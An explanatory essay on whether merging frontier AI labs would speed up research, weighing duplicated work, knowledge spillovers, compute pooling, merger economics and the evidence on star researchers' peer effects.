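# Would merging frontier AI labs speed up research? Team size, coordination costs and the concentration of top researchers

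## What merging labs would pool, and how to judge the result

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Several such labs work on much the same problems, with separate staffs and much secrecy. By some measures their results are very close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes. Arena ratings resemble chess ratings, so a model with a 25-point lead should win about 54 votes in 100.

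If four AI labs of similar size merged into one organisation, four times as many people could work from the same notes, and they could avoid repeating work that another of the labs had already done. But they would also have four times as many colleagues to keep informed, and they would follow one plan instead of four. Whether research would speed up depends partly on how large these effects are and partly on what the merged lab is compared with.

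Assuming the labs are equal in size is a simplification. Votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of how many researchers a lab has or how good its unreleased methods are. But the assumption sets aside the separate question of what happens when a strong lab acquires a weak one.

### What the research consists of

Research at a frontier lab is mostly trial and error on a very large scale. Someone thinks, for example, that a model would learn more from the same documents if the hard ones came later in training, and often writes the code to test the idea themselves. The team then trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares them. If the change helps, they test it at a larger size, because many changes that work on small models stop working on big ones. The few that still help are used in the next final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces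 the model customers use.

Research labour includes the work of the people in this cycle and that of AI agents when they do the same tasks. The agents' contribution is no longer negligible. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development, and similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

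Research compute is the computing power a lab uses for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. Much the same chips can do all three jobs, so chips that are training the next flagship model or serving paying customers are not available to a researcher who wants to test an idea.

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and directions are worth trying. It is the vaguest of these inputs, and some forecasters think it will matter most. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, included it in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, coding labour and research compute together determine how many experiments a lab completes, and the lab's taste multiplies the result. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and so gets roughly 3.7 times the value from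 each experiment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters raised the figure to 4. Both figures are tentative, since the forecasters describe many of their settings as intuitive guesses.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats a lab's taste in choosing experiments as the average over its researchers. Merging four labs whose people are equally good leaves that average unchanged, so in the model the merged lab runs more experiments but chooses them no better than before. One reader objected that the very best people probably contribute more than their share, because they set directions for everybody else. A member of the model's team replied that they had meant to replace the plain average but had run out of time. If the reader is right, a merger could also improve the choice of experiments, since the best few researchers from the four labs would set directions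 for everyone in the merged lab.

Labour, compute and taste together produce effective research output, which is the rate at which a lab's methods improve, counting only findings that are new to the lab and usable. A finding the lab could have read in a rival's paper doesn't count, and neither does a trick that nobody can fit into the training recipe, because it has no effect on the next model. One way to measure improvement is by how much training compute a lab needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If new methods halve that requirement, the lab's methods have become twice as good. A merger could change sales, the number of papers or the size of the latest model without changing this rate.

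### Why the question arises

Forecasts of AI progress often follow a single developer. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, centres on a fictional company called OpenBrain, with the other companies three to nine months behind. The group's later forecasts also focus on the leading company. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the milestone "Automated Coder" arrives when that company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a sensible way to simplify the arithmetic, but it gives the other labs almost no role. Other forecasters vary the number of developers. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sorts its scenarios by how fast AI research automates itself and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones hold the advanced systems.

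Some people want or expect a single developer. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both this recommendation and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

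A government could concentrate frontier AI development without merging any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, under which the US president can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government that used it to monopolise the necessary computing power might in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project, though she notes that the feasibility of this is contested. Such a project would acquire the chips first, and would gain the researchers only if they also joined.

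In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a coalition version. Several democratic governments, including the United States, would sponsor and oversee the project. The paper's author tentatively considers this the most desirable of the feasible options. According to Forethought's overview, the plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international project that set up the first global satellite communications network.

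These proposals mostly concern security and control, with speed as a means. People favour gathering researchers in one place for opposite reasons. The Commission wanted one big programme in order to win a race. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* assumes, as antitrust law ordinarily does, that competition speeds up progress, and concludes that mergers between competitors are good when a technology is dangerous enough that slower progress would be better. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who speculated in 2022 that DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, had hoped to get all the AI talent in one place so that safety-conscious people could take their time checking things. At least one side is wrong about whether merging speeds up research, unless the two are comparing it with different alternatives.

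No such merger looks close at the end of 2026. The Trump administration plans to name more than two dozen AI "national champions" and help them sell abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. Rival companies contribute tools and computing credits to a common effort, the Genesis Mission Consortium, but remain separate, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts put one company at the centre, has proposed spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

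### What to compare the merged lab with

A hypothetical case shows how much the comparison matters. Four equal labs each make ten findings a year, but they work on similar problems, and two labs independently make every finding. Their forty findings therefore include only twenty different ones. If the labs merged and stopped duplicating work, and nothing else changed, the same people would make forty different findings a year. But suppose the larger organisation's meetings, approvals and queues for chips halve what each person gets done. The merged lab then makes twenty findings a year, which is half the separate labs' total but the same number of different findings.

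| What one counts | Before the merger | After the merger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that one lab makes itself | 10 a year | 20 a year | doubles |
| Findings that one lab can use, if it picks up half of those it missed | 15 a year | 20 a year | up by a third |
| Different findings made by all the labs together | 20 a year | 20 a year | none |

Every row describes the same merger. Research appears to have doubled in speed when the merged lab is compared with any one of its predecessors, but the field as a whole discovers no more than before.

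The table's middle row accounts for what labs learn from each other. Researchers publish, change jobs and talk, and anyone can study a rival's product. The spillover share, s, is the fraction of other labs' findings that reaches a given lab soon enough to use. Evidence on its size is discussed with the case for merging. The table sets it at one half. If it were zero, the merger would double the number of findings the leading lab can use. If it were one, each lab could already use all twenty findings, so merging would add nothing. A merger can also reduce the number of findings a lab can use. If people in the merged lab got a third less done than before, it would make about thirteen findings a year, which is more than the ten a single lab used to make but fewer than the fifteen it could use.

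The right comparison depends on the question. The findings available to a single lab, wherever they came from, are the relevant measure for predicting when some lab will first reach a given capability. They are also the relevant measure for a government that wants its country's best lab to stay ahead of a foreign rival. For the growth of knowledge, or the number of different approaches tried, the relevant measure is the field's total. The output of one lab's own staff is not enough to settle either kind of question, though it is the natural baseline for anyone who reasons that a lab with four times the people would leave today's leader behind.

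Single-developer forecasts make that mistake easy. Their starting pace comes from estimates of recent progress, which at any leading lab includes what it learned from the others. The equations of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, as a reader summarised them in the discussion below its announcement, have no separate term for findings from elsewhere. The forecasters did not need one, since they were not asking about mergers. Someone who multiplied the model's staff by four to estimate the speed of a merged lab would be adding the rivals' staff while still counting what the lab used to learn from them as separate companies.

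### Staff, findings and compute

A merger can pool staff, findings and compute, but labs can also acquire or share these separately. A lab that hires away a rival's team gains the staff and what they know. Labs that agree to exchange internal results pool their findings without moving staff. Compute credits, like those in the Genesis Mission Consortium, don't move people or results between labs.

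Pooling findings can make research look faster in the first months after a merger. On the day of the merger, each lab's staff gain access to everything the other three had kept secret, and progress will look very fast while they work through the backlog. After that, progress depends on how quickly the merged staff make new findings. A merged lab could start with a large jump and then improve its methods more slowly than its predecessors did.

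Many of the claims that one project would be faster rest on compute. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the fullest discussion of whether to centralise, gives pooling compute as the reason to expect a speed-up and says nothing comparable about staff. Four labs that each do a final training run could do one between them, and use the saved compute for experiments or a much larger model.

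The separate question at issue here is whether four research staffs do better when they merge and share what they find. Compute matters because it limits what the staff can do. If four labs pool their people and their research compute, each researcher has the same share of chips as before. But if the new management uses the pooled chips for a single enormous training run, the researchers may have less compute for experiments than they had as rivals, and adding colleagues will not help them.

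### The main positions

Four positions recur, and few people hold just one. Forethought, for instance, gives some weight to several and declines to say how they balance out.

One view is that merging raises output, because people inside one organisation can see each other's results and need not repeat each other's work. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that splitting a company in two should lower the total productivity of its people, and supports this with the extreme case in which everyone works alone. That case shows only that some grouping is better than none, and the same author expects competition to speed up straightforward engineering.

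Others hold that extra researchers add little, with or without a merger, because good ideas and research compute are scarcer than people. They expect four times the staff to make much less than four times the progress, and the returns exponent, λ, expresses how much less. In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in coding labour matter less and less as the lab runs short of compute for experiments.

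A third group accepts that a merger would bring gains but expects organisational overhead to cancel them out. The coordination cost, c, is the fraction of output that goes to communication, management, integration and waiting for decisions, and it presumably grows with size. Forethought warns that a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, which could offset the benefit of pooled compute.

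The last position is that independent labs find more. When nobody knows which direction will work, several groups that choose for themselves will try things that a shared decision-maker would have rejected. Forethought lists reduced innovation among the ways a single project might slow the United States down. A single organisation could try to imitate this variety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for safety research, with a separate team for each agenda because it is unclear which will yield results. Her teams could also merge behind one direction if it looked particularly promising. Those who favour separate labs would object that a direction that looked unpromising to the people in charge would then lose its staff before anyone had found out whether it worked.

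## The case for merging: shared findings and less duplicated work

Any number of people can use a research finding at once, while a chip can run only one experiment at a time. If a researcher works out that a model learns more when the hard documents come late in training, thousands of others can apply the result without taking anything from her. Economists call such goods nonrival. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory can at least double its output by doubling all its inputs, but two teams that write the same blueprint produce only one useful blueprint between them.

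Secrecy leads AI labs to duplicate each other's work. When a lab keeps a method to itself, each rival must either do without it or spend its own staff time and experiments rediscovering it. In a merged lab, the first team to find the method could tell the others immediately, and they could move on to something nobody had tried. Sharing results would also save teams from repeating each other's failures. Rival labs can guess at some of the methods behind a finished model by studying it, but they learn almost nothing about the ideas its makers tried and dropped, so they probably repeat each other's failures even more often than their successes.

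### How much duplication could cost

Suppose the field has 100 good projects, and each of four labs picks 25 of them at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that a given lab passes over a given project is 0.75, so the chance that all four do is 0.75^4, or about 0.32. On average, the labs therefore complete about 68 different projects, and the other 32 or so they carry out are duplicates. A merged lab with the same staff could assign each project once and complete all 100, a gain of 46%.

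If four labs choose projects at random, merging them could increase the number of different projects they complete by at most 46%. The gain is largest when there are just enough good projects to keep everyone busy. With 1,000 good projects, the separate labs would rarely choose the same one. They would complete about 96 different projects, and merging would add only 4%. With 50 good projects, the separate labs would already complete 47, leaving only three more for the merged lab. Splitting the same staff among more labs raises the maximum gain from merging, but never above 58%.

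Real labs don't choose projects at random, and they may pursue the same few directions because their researchers read the same papers, react to the same product launches and often used to work together. If all four labs picked the same 25 projects, a merged lab could complete four times as many different ones. But labs may also specialise, or avoid problems they expect a rival to solve first, in which case merging would save less than the example suggests. Outsiders can't tell which tendency is stronger, because the labs don't publish lists of their projects.

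The example also counts every repeat as waste. A change that helps in one lab's small experiment may fail on a larger model or in different code, so a second team that independently gets the same result adds some evidence that it is reliable. But when both labs keep the result secret, neither knows that the other has confirmed it. A merged lab could choose to repeat only the doubtful results. Finally, the example assumes that every project succeeds for whoever tries it. In reality, one lab may succeed where another failed, which is the main argument for keeping labs independent.

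### Whether a merged lab would try as hard

The argument so far assumes that the merged staff would work as hard as before and have as large a budget. The merged company's owners might not want to pay for that. Economists have spent much of the past decade studying whether companies keep up their research effort after a merger, and they disagree.

*A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) models several identical firms, each with one lab, looking for the same new product. A firm that spends more on research has a better chance of finding it. If only one firm succeeds, it earns a prize of 1. If two succeed, competition cuts each firm's earnings to at most one half, and if three or more succeed, they earn nothing.

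Two of these firms then merge. Before the merger, each lab gained from succeeding even if the other also did, because it would still earn the smaller amount, partly by taking sales from the other. After the merger, a second success is worth nothing to the owner, who already has the product. The merged firm therefore spends less on each lab than the separate firms did. Firms outside the merger respond by spending more, but total research effort still falls if the industry has few enough firms. In Federico and colleagues' numerical example, it falls when there are fewer than 30, and there are far fewer frontier AI labs than that.

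The same economists built a richer version, in which the merged firm also gains from setting the prices of its two products together. Higher prices make a successful innovation more profitable, which encourages research. In the simulations in *Horizontal mergers and product innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017), this effect is weaker than the firm's reluctance to compete with itself, so innovation falls. But the result assumes that the merger brings no cost savings and that no knowledge passes between the labs, and shared knowledge is the main benefit that supporters of an AI merger expect. *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025), a survey of this literature, describes an extension in which the merger also makes research cheaper or more effective, and innovation rises if that improvement is large enough.

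Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, object to an earlier step, the assumption by Federico and colleagues that the merged firm goes on funding both labs equally. If two labs succeed with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The last term is the chance that both do, in which case one of the successes is wasted. A merged firm can shrink that waste by moving money from one lab to the other, or by closing one. Whether this benefits the firm depends on how quickly each lab's returns fall as its budget grows. If they fall fast enough, the firm does best by funding both labs equally, and Federico and colleagues are right that research declines. (The exact condition is that the logarithm of the probability of failure must be a convex function of spending.) If they fall more slowly, the firm does better by concentrating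 its money, and the merger can make the discovery more likely.

Denicolò and Polo consider a case where a lab's chance of success is the square root of its spending, so spending 1 guarantees success. Their formulas give the following chances that someone makes the discovery.

| Value of the discovery | Two separate firms | Merged firm that funds both labs equally | Merged firm that may close a lab |
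|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 89% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 100% |

When the discovery is worth only what it would cost to guarantee it, the merger reduces research even if the merged firm may close a lab. When it is worth two or three times that cost, the conclusion reverses depending on whether the firm may close a lab. The merged firm can also save money. For a discovery worth 3, the separate firms spend about 1.5 in total and still fail 2% of the time, while the merged firm spends 1 and always succeeds.

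The favourable column depends on the assumption that one lab can make success certain, or nearly certain, by spending enough. This seems reasonable for a well-understood engineering job, such as making a known training method run on a new chip. It is less convincing for an open research question, where no amount of spending guarantees success. But Denicolò and Polo report that mergers are more likely to help when the labs' successes and failures tend to coincide, as they probably do when labs copy one another's general approach.

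In *Mergers and R&D Investment*, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026) show that a merger can raise or lower research, depending on details such as how steeply research costs rise. The effect also depends on what the merged firm's divisions share. If one division's research makes another's more productive, a merger becomes more likely to raise research spending. But if one division can adopt the other's finished innovations, spending sometimes falls, because each can wait for the other to do the work.

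Separate firms can also delay research by waiting for each other's results. *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation*, by Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, models two firms that don't know whether a research direction can work. Each can watch the other, so each has a reason to hold back and let its rival test the direction first. A merged firm has no rival to wait for, so it searches harder and makes the first discovery sooner, though it may then drop follow-up work that would compete with that discovery. In this model, mergers look better the less certain it is that the direction will work.

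These models explain how much a company would choose to spend on research, which is not quite the same as how much a given staff could discover. The argument of Federico and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that a profit-seeking owner would keep paying for all four AI labs' researchers and chips after a merger, but no reason to think the researchers would discover less if they kept their jobs and chips. There is less reason for doubt if the merged lab still has strong foreign rivals, or if a government runs it for reasons other than profit. Forethought adds that teams within a single project might keep racing each other.

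The two 2017–2018 models that started the dispute also include only one possible discovery. In Denicolò and Polo's model, the merged firm saves money when it closes a lab, but the model doesn't cover what the staff do next. AI labs have many possible discoveries to pursue, so staff on a duplicate project could start one of the 32 projects that nobody had picked. For a field with plenty of untried ideas, both models probably leave out the largest gain from merging.

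### Why pooled compute may matter more

In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson weigh the speed-up from pooled compute against bureaucracy, reduced innovation and China's possible response to centralisation. China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate the size of any of these effects, and they leave the net result open.

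Hadshar and Davidson also question whether economies of scale would leave only one project. As training runs become more expensive, fewer companies can afford them. But if the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, a second project can split the market and still cover its costs. This would be wasteful if the two projects did the same work, though they think competition might produce enough extra innovation to make up for the waste. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, so their conclusion depends little on their doubts about speed.

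Statistical evidence supports their emphasis on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The best model in their last period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best in their first, and better methods could not match the effect of an increase that large. Pooling chips might therefore produce a much better model without any improvement in methods, so the case for merging research staffs depends on how much each lab still has to learn from the others.

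### How fast findings already spread

The more the labs already learn from each other, the less a merger can add. Forecasters often assume that every lab learns everything the others discover. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, uses a model in which better algorithms benefit every developer equally. The paper calls this a simplification, because a leading company may have secret methods and private data, or innovations that work only with its own combination of models, hardware and software. A merger would give all the staff access to the secret methods and data immediately. It would help less with methods that depend on one lab's systems, since staff from the other labs would have to adopt those systems first.

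Much of the knowledge that spreads between labs moves with people who change jobs. According to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Not everyone who left joined a rival, but when a fifth to a third of recent hires leave within two years, many people outside a lab know roughly what it was doing a year ago.

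Researchers continued to move between labs in 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, which had launched publicly less than a year earlier, for OpenAI. In August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described leading researchers as swapping between rival labs "at dizzying speed". Someone who moves can tell new colleagues which approaches worked and which wasted months. They can't lawfully bring their old lab's code or data, and if a noncompete agreement delays their start, some of what they know goes out of date in the meantime.

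Staff departures may also make research less worth funding, because a company presumably invests less in a discovery if the people who made it can leave and use it to compete. Trammell mentions growth models in which technology would advance far faster if researchers were not tempted to leave and found competitors. A merger would give researchers fewer other labs to join, but they could still found a new one, and those unhappy with the merger might do so.

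Labs also learn from one another's products. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but did not publish the details. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several tests, and published both the model and a description of how it was trained. Every other lab could then read about a working method, a little over four months after OpenAI had shown that one existed.

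OpenAI had the method to itself for longer than those four months, because it must have known that the approach worked long before it had a product to release. The four-month gap may also suggest that DeepSeek learned more from OpenAI than it did. Knowing that something is possible saves a lab from exploring directions that lead nowhere, but DeepSeek's researchers still had to find a method that worked, and they may have been partway there already. In a merged lab, they would not have had to search for a method that OpenAI had already found.

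### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, provide a longer record. Their developers mostly work outside the leading closed labs, so the time these models take to match a closed model gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts.

In late 2024 the lag was still long. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that DeepSeek's V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses different tests, puts the same DeepSeek model almost ten months behind. By October 2025 Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, estimated an average lag of three months. Its estimate for early 2026 was four months, while the tracker showed gaps of about two to three and a half months for recent releases.

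Frontier labs probably learn from each other faster than this, because they have more chips and more experienced staff than most open-weight developers, and they hire one another's people. But the lag is a poor measure of how fast ideas spread. A follower can close the gap by making its own discoveries, training on the answers of a leader's model, or preparing for the public tests that go into these indexes. Its scores then catch up without it learning the leader's methods, so it could still learn a lot from a merger.

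Mertens and colleagues tried to separate shared from private progress directly. They took models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and the company that made it. They counted an improvement as shared progress if every company's models did better in a later period with the same compute. If one company's models did better than others throughout, they attributed the advantage to that company's "secret sauce". They found that shared progress between the first period and the last was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

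They then broke down the difference between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They measured it in log-odds, a scale on which separate contributions add up. Shared progress contributed 0.7 and company differences 0.3. When they looked for the smallest models that could reach a modest score, shared progress again contributed 0.7, but company differences contributed 0.8. If shared progress consists of findings that spread and company differences of findings that did not, about 70% of findings spread in the frontier comparison and 47% in the comparison of small models.

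Both percentages could easily be too high. The company figures come from particular pairs, Meta and OpenAI in one case and Google and Nvidia in the other, and they measure only how far one company was ahead. Four labs with equally valuable but completely different secrets would show no difference, so the method would count all their private gains as shared progress, even though a merger would help such labs the most. There is also an error in the other direction, because a company's advantage can come from better data or more careful engineering, which are not findings in the sense used here. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates for many models whose sizes are secret.

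Mertens and colleagues found large differences within companies too. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after allowing for company and release period. Some of these models had different purposes, and their developers were experimenting, which could explain part of the spread. The spread is also consistent with teams in the same company not always using each other's best methods. If so, teams in a merged lab would not share everything they knew either.

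### A plausible range for the spillover share

Another way to estimate the spillover share, s, is from the time lags. Suppose a finding stays useful for a year before something better replaces it, and rivals get it after four months. They have it for eight of its twelve useful months, so it is reasonable to count two thirds of it as shared. If findings go out of date in six months, the same delay leaves rivals two of six months, or one third. Some findings, particularly those from failed experiments, never reach rivals, which lowers both figures. Nobody has measured how long a finding stays useful at a frontier lab, and faster progress would shorten that time.

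The evidence makes a spillover share between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, with 0.5 as a reasonable middle value. The share would be nearer 0.3 if labs have many different secrets and their methods quickly become outdated, and nearer 0.7 if staff move often and products reveal most of what matters. A value near 0 is unlikely because rivals reproduced reasoning models quickly, and a value near 1 is unlikely because differences between companies have lasted.

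In the duplication example, each lab completes 25 projects itself, and the other three complete about 43 that it lacks. Each lab can use about 38 findings with a spillover share of 0.3 and about 55 with a share of 0.7. The merged lab could use 100, which is 1.8 to 2.6 times as many, but the field would produce only 46% more distinct findings. These gains assume that the merged staff lose no time to coordination and that rivals' findings reach a lab only after it has chosen its projects. If findings arrive earlier, labs can drop projects that another lab has finished, so merging avoids less duplication.

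## Whether top researchers make one another more productive

In the duplication example, a project takes the same effort whichever researchers do it. But AI companies hire as if researchers differ, competing hardest for a small number of well-known people. A merger is appealing partly because those people could then work together.

Top researchers may produce far more than typical ones, and gathering them in one lab may make each produce even more. If only the first claim is true, a merger by itself changes little, because these researchers were just as productive at their old labs. The merged lab would gain more only if there are peer effects, which are changes in one researcher's output caused by the presence or quality of colleagues, or if its best researchers direct more of the work, which could help even if nobody's own output changed.

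### How far the best people's judgement could stretch

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation increase in ability multiplies a researcher's taste by the same factor. That factor is about 1.5, because in the model a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

This spread is narrow by the standards of science. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) cites Lotka's 1926 observation that 6% of physicists produced more than half of all papers. In the model, the top 6% of researchers have only about 13% of the total taste. Part of the gap arises because taste covers only the value of each experiment, whereas a count of papers also reflects funding, assistants and hours worked. But nobody has measured taste well. The forecasters checked the shape of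 their curve against 12 survey answers and warned readers not to put much weight on the result.

The model averages taste over all staff, so merging four similar labs doesn't change the average. But a merger could help if a few people set directions for everyone else. Suppose the best 100 people in a lab of 1,000 decide what the rest work on. Under the model's distribution of taste, their average is 2.14 times the median researcher's. If four such labs merge and the best 100 of the 4,000 decide, the average rises to 2.72, a gain of 27%. With the forecasters' later setting of 4 in place of 3.7, the gain is 29%.

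The 100 must then direct four times as many people. If they can't keep up, the merged lab has to add directors from further down the ranking, and the gain shrinks.

| Lab | People who set directions | Their average taste (median = 1) | Staff for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 1,000 staff | 100 | 2.14 | 10 |
| Merged, 4,000 staff | 100 | 2.72 | 40 |
| Merged, 4,000 staff | 200 | 2.43 | 20 |
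| Merged, 4,000 staff | 400 | 2.14 | 10 |

A single lab of 1,000 could also get the 27% by leaving every decision to its best 25 people. They have the same average taste as the best 100 in a lab of 4,000, and each would direct the same number of people, 40. If labs don't already do this, it is presumably because 25 people can't follow what the other 975 are doing.

Merging therefore improves the choice of experiments only if the number of directors needed depends more on the number of research directions than on the number of staff. That may be partly true. If the field has 100 directions worth pursuing and each needs one person with good judgement, four separate labs that pursue all of them need 400 such people, while a merged lab needs 100. But a direction with 40 people on it produces more results to interpret and more small decisions to make than one with ten, so one person may not be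 enough to lead it.

The gain also depends on how unequal taste is. If taste were still lognormal but as unequal as the output of Lotka's physicists, the best 100 of 4,000 would have more than twice the average taste of the best 100 of 1,000. The calculation assumes that the merged lab can identify its best people. Dividing the 100 places equally among the four old labs would barely lower the group's average taste, since labs of equal quality have about equally many of the top people. Giving the places to the most senior people could lower it much more.

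Taste might also improve because staff at a merged lab could see the results of all four labs' experiments, including the failures. One reader of the model argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it becomes outdated as the field changes. The labs would need to share records of their experiments, but not necessarily put their staff in the same office.

### When a top scientist dies or loses a job

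Peer effects are hard to measure because good researchers choose good colleagues. A strong department may be productive because its members help one another, or because it hired people who would have done well anywhere. Economists therefore look for cases where researchers lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. They matched nearly all of the 5,267 co-authors on the staff of US medical schools with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died. They measured output by counting each person's papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. After the death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers written without the deceased scientist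 fell by about 5%. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and their output did not recover.

Azoulay and colleagues tried to work out what the co-authors had lost. Co-authors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and the star's ties to grant committees made no difference. But the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's suffered a larger fall, estimated at 12.2%. Co-authors whose names had appeared with the star's only in the middle of a long author list, which in the life sciences usually means little contact, had no net loss. The star's ideas seem to have mattered more than the star's money or physical presence, and mainly to people who had actually worked with the star.

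Helpfulness seems to matter as well as brilliance. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Oettl (2012), which found that when especially helpful scientists died, their co-authors' papers declined in quality but not in number.

A fall of 5 to 8% for each of 47 people adds up to the work of two to four average co-authors, so one top scientist can be worth a good deal to others. A merger might not create the same value, because the deaths ended collaborations that had begun an average of 11 years earlier, while a merger only makes new ones possible. Most of the co-authors ran their own laboratories, whereas researchers at an AI lab share code and chips and may depend on one another more.

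The Nazi dismissals of university staff provide a test of how much scientists benefit from simply sharing a department with their colleagues. In 1933 and 1934 the government removed about 14% of the physicists, 13% of the chemists and 18% of the mathematicians at German universities, because they were Jewish or because it considered them politically unreliable. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen lost 11 mathematicians. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) used university records and journal articles from 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists who stayed in departments that lost colleagues with those in departments that did not.

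The dismissals had no detectable effect on how much the remaining scientists published, even for those who had lost colleagues in their own specialism, such as theoretical physicists whose department lost other theoretical physicists. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reaches the same conclusion and adds that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers. The lack of a fall is more striking because extra teaching and general disruption should have reduced the remaining scientists' output. They might have hidden a loss by working harder to win the vacant professorships, but Waldinger found that scientists in depleted departments were no more likely to obtain one.

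In Waldinger's 2008 draft, losing a co-author of average quality did reduce output, by 12.5% for an average physicist and 16.5% for an average chemist. Only people who had written with that scientist in the previous four years lost output. Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, found that earlier collaborators lost almost as much as recent ones. The abstract of the published version of Waldinger's study gives only the result for local colleagues, so the estimates for co-authors deserve less weight.

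Both studies suggest that people benefit from those they work with and gain little from others nearby. This may not hold for AI labs. Science relied less on teams in the 1930s, which Agrawal and colleagues suggest may explain why Waldinger found no effect within departments. A training run at a frontier lab involves far more people than a typical paper did then. But if colleagues are valuable because of teamwork, a merger would help only the people whose teams it changed.

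### Stars as recruiters

The universities as a whole did lose output. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Waldinger later found that losing 10% of scientific staff reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment to wartime bombing caused a temporary reduction a quarter as large. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Waldinger attributed the large losses partly to recruitment, because departments without their stars could no longer attract other successful scientists.

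Agrawal and colleagues followed 140 evolutionary biology departments from 1980 to 2008, and 106 of them hired a star. After the star arrived, the department's output per scientist rose by about 46%, excluding the star's own papers. The scientists already there produced no more than before. Most of the gain came from new recruits, whose average quality, judged by their earlier publications, rose by about 64%.

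Among existing staff, the 9% who had cited the star's work roughly doubled their output, and joint projects with the star accounted for much of the increase. The output of the other 91% may have fallen slightly, perhaps because money and new posts went to the star's area, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Departments could also have hired stars when they were becoming richer for other reasons. Agrawal and colleagues saw no sign of improvement before the stars arrived, but they still advise caution about cause and effect.

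Frontier labs probably have more in common with the best of these departments than with the average one, and the best gained least. At the 25 departments with the most research, total output did not rise after a star arrived, and output per existing scientist fell by almost half. That fall is too large to attribute confidently to one new colleague, and some of it may reflect older staff doing less research. Still, these results give no reason to think that a lab with hundreds of strong researchers would make them more productive by adding more.

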